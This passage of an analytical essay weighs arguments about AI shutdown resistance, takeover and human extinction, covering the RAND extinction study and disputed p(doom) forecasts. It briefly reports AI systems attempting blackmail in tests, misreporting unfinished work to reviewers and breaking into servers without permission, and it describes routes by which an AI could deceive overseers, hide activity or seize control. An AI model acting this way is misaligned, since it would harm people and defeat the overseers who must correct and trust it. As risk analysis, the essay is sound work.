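Then its operators urgently ask it to stop. It reasons that they may have noticed something it missed, and raises the chance of disaster to 5%:

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 1000 = -40.5$$

The machine should now choose to be switched off. The numbers are invented, but Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want rests on the same reasoning.

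The argument depends on the 1,000 points. A machine that counted nothing but paperclips would learn from the request only that someone was about to interfere with its paperclips. Thorstad accepts that the machine has to care at least somewhat about people or their wishes. He argues that this requires much less than perfect alignment, since his dog does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. That seems right, although a dog also lacks the power to do much damage, and people might not discover how slightly a machine cared about them until it had a good deal of power.

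Developers could instead try to remove the reason for resisting shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they keep running. In their small grid games, an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. An ordinary agent learns to press the button if a longer game lets it collect more coins. The team's agents were trained to choose at random between a short game and a long one, then collect as many coins as they could in the time available. They nearly always did this well.

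Thorstad objects that this makes an agent less useful. Even if the longer game has a thousand more coins, the agent ignores them about half the time. People might accept this loss of usefulness in a system that could do great harm. But companies compete on how much their agents get done, so someone would have to persuade or require them to accept it.

### Whether people could avoid building agents

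In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) argues that the whole problem comes from assuming that an AI must be an autonomous agent. Most AI programs in 2014 were not autonomous agents. A program that tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones has "no will of its own" and no goal beyond giving the right answer. Özkural thinks a much more intelligent machine could be equally passive, and that the simplest way to avoid harmful drives is to avoid autonomy.

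This is a good reply to the claim that intelligent systems *must* seek power. Turner's theorem doesn't apply to a system that takes no actions in the world. But Özkural accepts that open-ended goals can be harmful in fully autonomous agents, so Özkural and Omohundro mostly disagree about whether people will build such agents.

Tarsney thinks people will choose to create increasingly agentic systems even if nothing forces them to, because a system that can carry out a complicated plan can replace human labour. Mitchell and colleagues note that in late 2024 companies began to market AI agents as the next big advance, for jobs such as organising meetings and writing social media posts.

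Mitchell and colleagues propose that nobody should develop *fully* autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits. Under this proposal, an agent might choose among functions that people had written and approved, but it could not create new ones. This would close off many routes to power that the designers had not thought of, but it would also rule out much of what makes agents valuable to programmers and researchers. The agents in Kirgis's experiment, for example, did all the engineering for a research project without help.

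Özkural also objects that the case for extinction depends on a long chain of unlikely events. Joseph Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad sets out, has six steps, from the possibility of building powerful agents to the catastrophe of human disempowerment. The chance of all six is about 1.6% if each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, and about 26% if each has an 80% chance. Özkural is right that a long chain lowers the overall probability, but the result depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody knows how to measure.

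### A system whose goals all came from people

Premise 1, in its third sense, is that a machine has only the goals people supplied. Even if this is true of a machine's final goals, the machine may adopt other goals as means to them. For example, a machine given the goal of keeping a factory running might resist being switched off, because it cannot run the factory once it is off, even if its makers never thought about the off switch. A defender of the premise can answer, as Samuel would, that this subsidiary goal also comes from people because it follows from the one they chose. But premise 1 then allows a machine to resist shutdown, so it no longer gives any reason to feel safe.

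The arguments for instrumental convergence do not show that such a machine *will* resist. It will do so only if its task is open-ended enough to make resistance worthwhile, it gives too little weight to what people ask, and it has an opportunity. People have some influence over all three conditions. The best evidence so far is that most models researchers have tested allow shutdown when clearly instructed to, though little was at stake in those tests.

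People can also make the pursuit of power an explicit goal. Özkural's paper examines "maximize control" and "maximize capital" among the goals that someone might give a machine. We can predict without a theorem that a machine with either goal would seek power, and a company might well see nothing wrong with telling a machine to maximize capital.

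## What killing everyone would require

A machine that sought power, or that helped a murderer, would still be far from killing everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines what else that would require. Hiltzik relied on the report when he dismissed the threat of extinction, but its findings are less one-sided than his column suggests.

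### How the RAND team approached the question

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether AI could cause human extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. A disaster that ended civilisation but left survivors would not count. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try.

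The RAND team examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often call threats to human existence. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis that AI cannot cause human extinction, but failing to find one among these three would not prove it. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory complains that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these methods. That is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is impossible. A reader of the reply objected, also fairly, that it names no other method.

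### Nuclear war, disease and heat

The team considered three ways in which AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or AI might take control of the weapons without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

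That conclusion rests mostly on the limits of the weapons. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. If this is right, a doomsday machine like the one in *Dr. Strangelove*, connected to today's arsenals, could kill an enormous number of people but probably not everyone. The same is true of a war started by a false alarm. The Existential Risk Observatory finds this "hardly comforting", since the RAND team took two of the three routes to nuclear war seriously and ruled out only extinction.

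For disease, the basic arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a disease infects all 8 billion people and kills 99.99% of them:

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - 0.9999) = 800{,}000 \text{ survivors}$$

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. By that standard, even a disease that killed 99.9999% of people would not cause extinction, because it would leave about 8,000 alive.

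No disease would infect everyone, though, so the number of survivors depends on two shares:

$$\text{survivors} = 8 \text{ billion} \times (1 - \text{share infected} \times \text{share of those who die})$$

If a disease infected 99% of people and killed every one of them, 80 million would still be alive. The RAND team saw these survivors as the main obstacle, since communities would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening, and an attacker would have to reach them or kill them in some other way. Vermeer still calls disease a plausible extinction threat, because he thinks engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. The report is more cautious, and according to The Sociable, the team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but could not rule it out.

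Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles if they had to. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He writes that a smaller mass of these gases than the plastic people make each year would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that might falsify their hypothesis. They added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it, so the danger may have little to do with AI in particular.

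Hiltzik writes that the team thought they should probably rule out extinction threats. Vermeer, however, concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about, but that it is "not absurd" to say it could happen.

The arithmetic for a single disaster also leaves out the effects of further disasters. The team pointed out that an attacker might combine methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be less able to withstand another. The second catastrophe could be natural. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that the Earth has been through cataclysms that might wipe people out if they happened now. Eight hundred thousand survivors with no hospitals or power stations would be in more danger from such an event than today's eight billion people are.

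### The four requirements and today's systems

From the three scenarios, the team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. It would need the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide its actions for long enough.
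4. It would need to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail.

No existing AI system is known to have the objective of killing everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world. The model that Betley's team retrained on flawed code sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, but writing that is very different from working for months to make it happen.

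A merely programmed machine could meet this requirement more easily than the others, because a person could give it the objective. The argument that AI does only what it is programmed to do excludes only a machine that arrives at the objective by itself. The RAND team wrote that an "actor" would have to be seeking extinction. That actor could be a person using a machine or the machine itself, so Hiltzik goes further than the team did when he writes that all three threats require human action.

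The evidence on physical control is more mixed. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers without permission, but running a chemical plant for a purpose its owners would oppose is much harder than copying files from a server. Axios lists much better access to real-world systems among the improvements AI would need. Most beginners in the biology trial failed at the laboratory work, even with the leading models of mid-2025.

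Robots could lower the barrier to killing everyone. In a paper on robots and advanced AI, RAND researchers raise the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away" from acting for a hostile AI. They also think that existing good practice, properly applied, could reduce the risk. Another RAND publication presents a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The Existential Risk Observatory doubts that an AI would need robots, since it could hire people or trick them into doing the work.

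A machine does not need to think to control physical equipment that people have connected it to. Ordinary software already opens valves and runs furnaces. But to take control of equipment that people are defending, the machine would have to respond to whatever the defenders did, and nobody could write all those responses in advance.

Today's models have some of the skills the third requirement calls for. In tests, one model tried to blackmail a supervisor, and Redwood Research described systems that convinced reviewers they had done work they hadn't done. OpenAI also took a week to notice the Hugging Face break-in, though lax supervision explains the delay better than any skill at hiding. An AI that tried to heat the planet would have to hide industrial production from international monitoring, probably for years, while people were looking for it.

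Even a simple program can mislead people briefly, as NORAD's test software did in 1979. To keep deceiving people who ask questions, a machine needs replies that fit questions nobody foresaw. A program with a fixed list of messages can't produce those replies, but a language model can, or a human accomplice could do the talking.

Existing systems are furthest from meeting the fourth requirement, because they depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. The RAND team thought that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that had not yet found every isolated community would then stop running before it could kill everyone.

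The requirement that an AI survive without human maintainers fits disease much better than heat, because once the gases are in the air, the planet gets hotter whether or not any machine is still running. According to The Sociable, the RAND team listed three minimum capabilities for the heating scenario: organising the manufacture of the gases, hiding it and having the objective. Surviving without human maintainers was not among them. Vermeer's statement that an AI would need all four capabilities therefore looks too strong for the heating scenario, which came closest to refuting his hypothesis.

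### Whether extinction has to be the aim

Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He means that the AI would have to kill everyone on purpose, though he thinks that someone could create an AI that met all four requirements "perhaps even unintentionally".

Many people who fear extinction reject that last condition. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they think a machine could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else. People have wiped out other species this way, by clearing the forests those species lived in.

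The two sides make different assumptions about whether people could still interfere. In the heating scenario, the RAND team argued that extinction would require intent because manufacturing on such a scale would have to be hidden from human observers, and nobody does that by accident. This is convincing as long as people could stop the manufacturing. If they had already lost that power, a machine would not need to hide it, and could make the Earth uninhabitable just by running more and more factories, without intending to harm anyone.

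The by-product argument assumes that the machine has already escaped human control, that its activity grows until people cannot live anywhere, and that it gives their survival almost no weight. A machine that gave human survival even slight weight could prevent extinction by keeping a few thousand people alive, which would take very little of its resources. If its only goal were to run its factories, it would have no reason to use any resources this way.

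The Existential Risk Observatory makes a different objection, that the RAND team started at the wrong end. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a territory they want. In 1940 German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with about 9 million inhabitants, surrendered:

$$\frac{1{,}150}{9{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.013\%$$

If the same proportion of the world's population died, that would be about a million deaths. The organisation therefore argues that taking control is much easier than killing everyone directly. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". It might not need much force, because it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal money to hire them.

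The ratio is poor evidence, however. The German army had already overrun much of the Netherlands, so the bombing was not the only reason for the surrender. Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians to German bombing in 1940 and 1941, a larger share of its population, and did not surrender. The Dutch were also free again five years later, which shows that control can be temporary, although they had outside help that humanity as a whole would not have.

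A commenter said the reply "moves the goalpost", since the RAND team had deliberately studied ways of killing everyone, not ways of taking power. The author answered that whoever has power over a population can set one part of it to kill another, as in many genocides, and that an AI that kept its power would have billions of years to finish. This answers the second, third and fourth requirements well, because a ruler doesn't need to hide, already controls the factories, and can keep people alive to do maintenance until machines can replace them.

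The first requirement still applies. The Observatory writes that an AI in control could cause extinction "if desired", so the Observatory still has to explain why the AI would want to. The by-product argument offers an explanation, but many people have ruled over others without wanting them dead. If an AI valued people, or found them useful, it might rule them indefinitely.

Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases. These measures would make extinction harder for either a machine or a person to cause, but they depend on people still being in charge. He also supports research on AI safety but opposes shutting AI development down, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The Observatory thinks it would be irresponsible to wait and see.

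### What Hubinger and Christiano predicted

Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction in the strict sense within a decade. Harford (2026) quotes him in *The problem with P(doom)* as saying that AI "could kill all humans".

According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, began a series of lectures in Toronto in November by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if people could no longer keep their surroundings habitable, but he treated those deaths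 as separate from the takeover itself. The subtitle of Wells's article has him saying that AI will probably kill *most* of us, which is still not extinction, since 800 million people would be left if nine in ten died.

Reports of his figures can be confusing because the figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | A takeover within one year | Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* |
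| Nearly 50% | A takeover within three years, if AI companies fail to take proactive steps | EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) |
| 1 in 3 | A superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within one year, if nothing slows development | Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano* |

The last of these is about what a machine could do, and not about whether it would. None of them is a probability of extinction. To get one, Christiano would need another number:

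$$P(\text{extinction after takeover}) = P(\text{takeover}) \times P(\text{everyone dies} \mid \text{takeover})$$

If the chance of takeover is 50% and everyone dies in one takeover out of five, the chance of extinction is 10%, close to Hubinger's figure. If everyone dies in one takeover out of a hundred, it is 0.5%. So somebody could agree with Christiano about takeover and still think extinction very unlikely. His 50% also assumes that the companies don't take the steps he wants, so if they did and no takeover followed, that would not show he had been wrong.

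### Whether such numbers are forecasts or prophecies

Hiltzik quotes Vermeer as saying that people present these numbers as quantitative forecasts by qualified experts, but that they are "better understood as prophecies". Vermeer objects that every one depends on untestable assumptions about the events that would lead to extinction.

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) similarly argues that there is no sound basis for calculating the odds that AI will cause human extinction. Rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. Shendruk, a data journalist, describes a 2022 exercise in which 169 experts in AI and forecasting estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The highest group median was 4.75%, while individual answers ran from 0% to about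 75%. She thinks that combining such guesses just turns many baseless numbers into one. According to Axios, even Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

People also use the same number for different events. Shendruk defines "p(doom)" as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and lists Dario Amodei at 10–25%. Axios reports the same range as Amodei's estimate of a catastrophic outcome, which people might survive. Shendruk also writes at one point that Hubinger's 10% applies to 2030, though Hubinger said the next decade and it was Jacob Coxon who said the end of this one. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worries that people will repeat a warning in this way until it becomes a date. He adds that evidence that AI could contribute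 to a major cyberattack cannot by itself establish how likely extinction is.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, is involved in a project that tries to do better by including disasters that people can observe. It estimates the chance that AI will cause disasters ranging from a billion pounds in losses or a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. According to Harford, its AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

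These figures contradict Hubinger's. A disaster that kills everyone also kills a tenth of everyone, so extinction can't be more likely than the death of at least a tenth. Yet Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% within ten years, while the project puts the chance of the far smaller disaster below 5% over more than twenty. At least one of these estimates is badly wrong, and nobody can yet show which.

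Smaller disasters are a useful guide to larger ones only if the larger ones build up gradually. Many accidents with AI would be a reason to expect worse ones. But a machine that planned ahead and still depended on people would have a reason to behave well until it no longer needed them, so the record of small disasters would look reassuring until the large one happened. Even if the project does well on everything it can check, it could still be wrong about extinction.

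Vermeer's objection applies to low estimates as well as high ones. His conclusion that extinction would be very hard to cause depends on assumptions nobody can test, such as whether isolated communities would survive. Without a reliable number, there is no more reason to choose 0.1% than 10%. Davila Montenegro accepts that extinction caused by AI has no historical frequency, but thinks researchers can still study the mechanisms and test parts of them. He thinks a credible forecast should state its assumptions and which observations would change it.

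He also warns against simply multiplying guessed probabilities, because the uncertainties may be linked. Suppose a future AI has a one in ten chance of meeting each of RAND's four requirements. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting them all is one in 10,000. But they may not be independent, since an AI that was very good at persuading people could get them to connect it to physical systems and build the robots that would replace them. If an AI that met one requirement always met the other three, the chance would be one in ten. The same guesses can therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which assumption was used.
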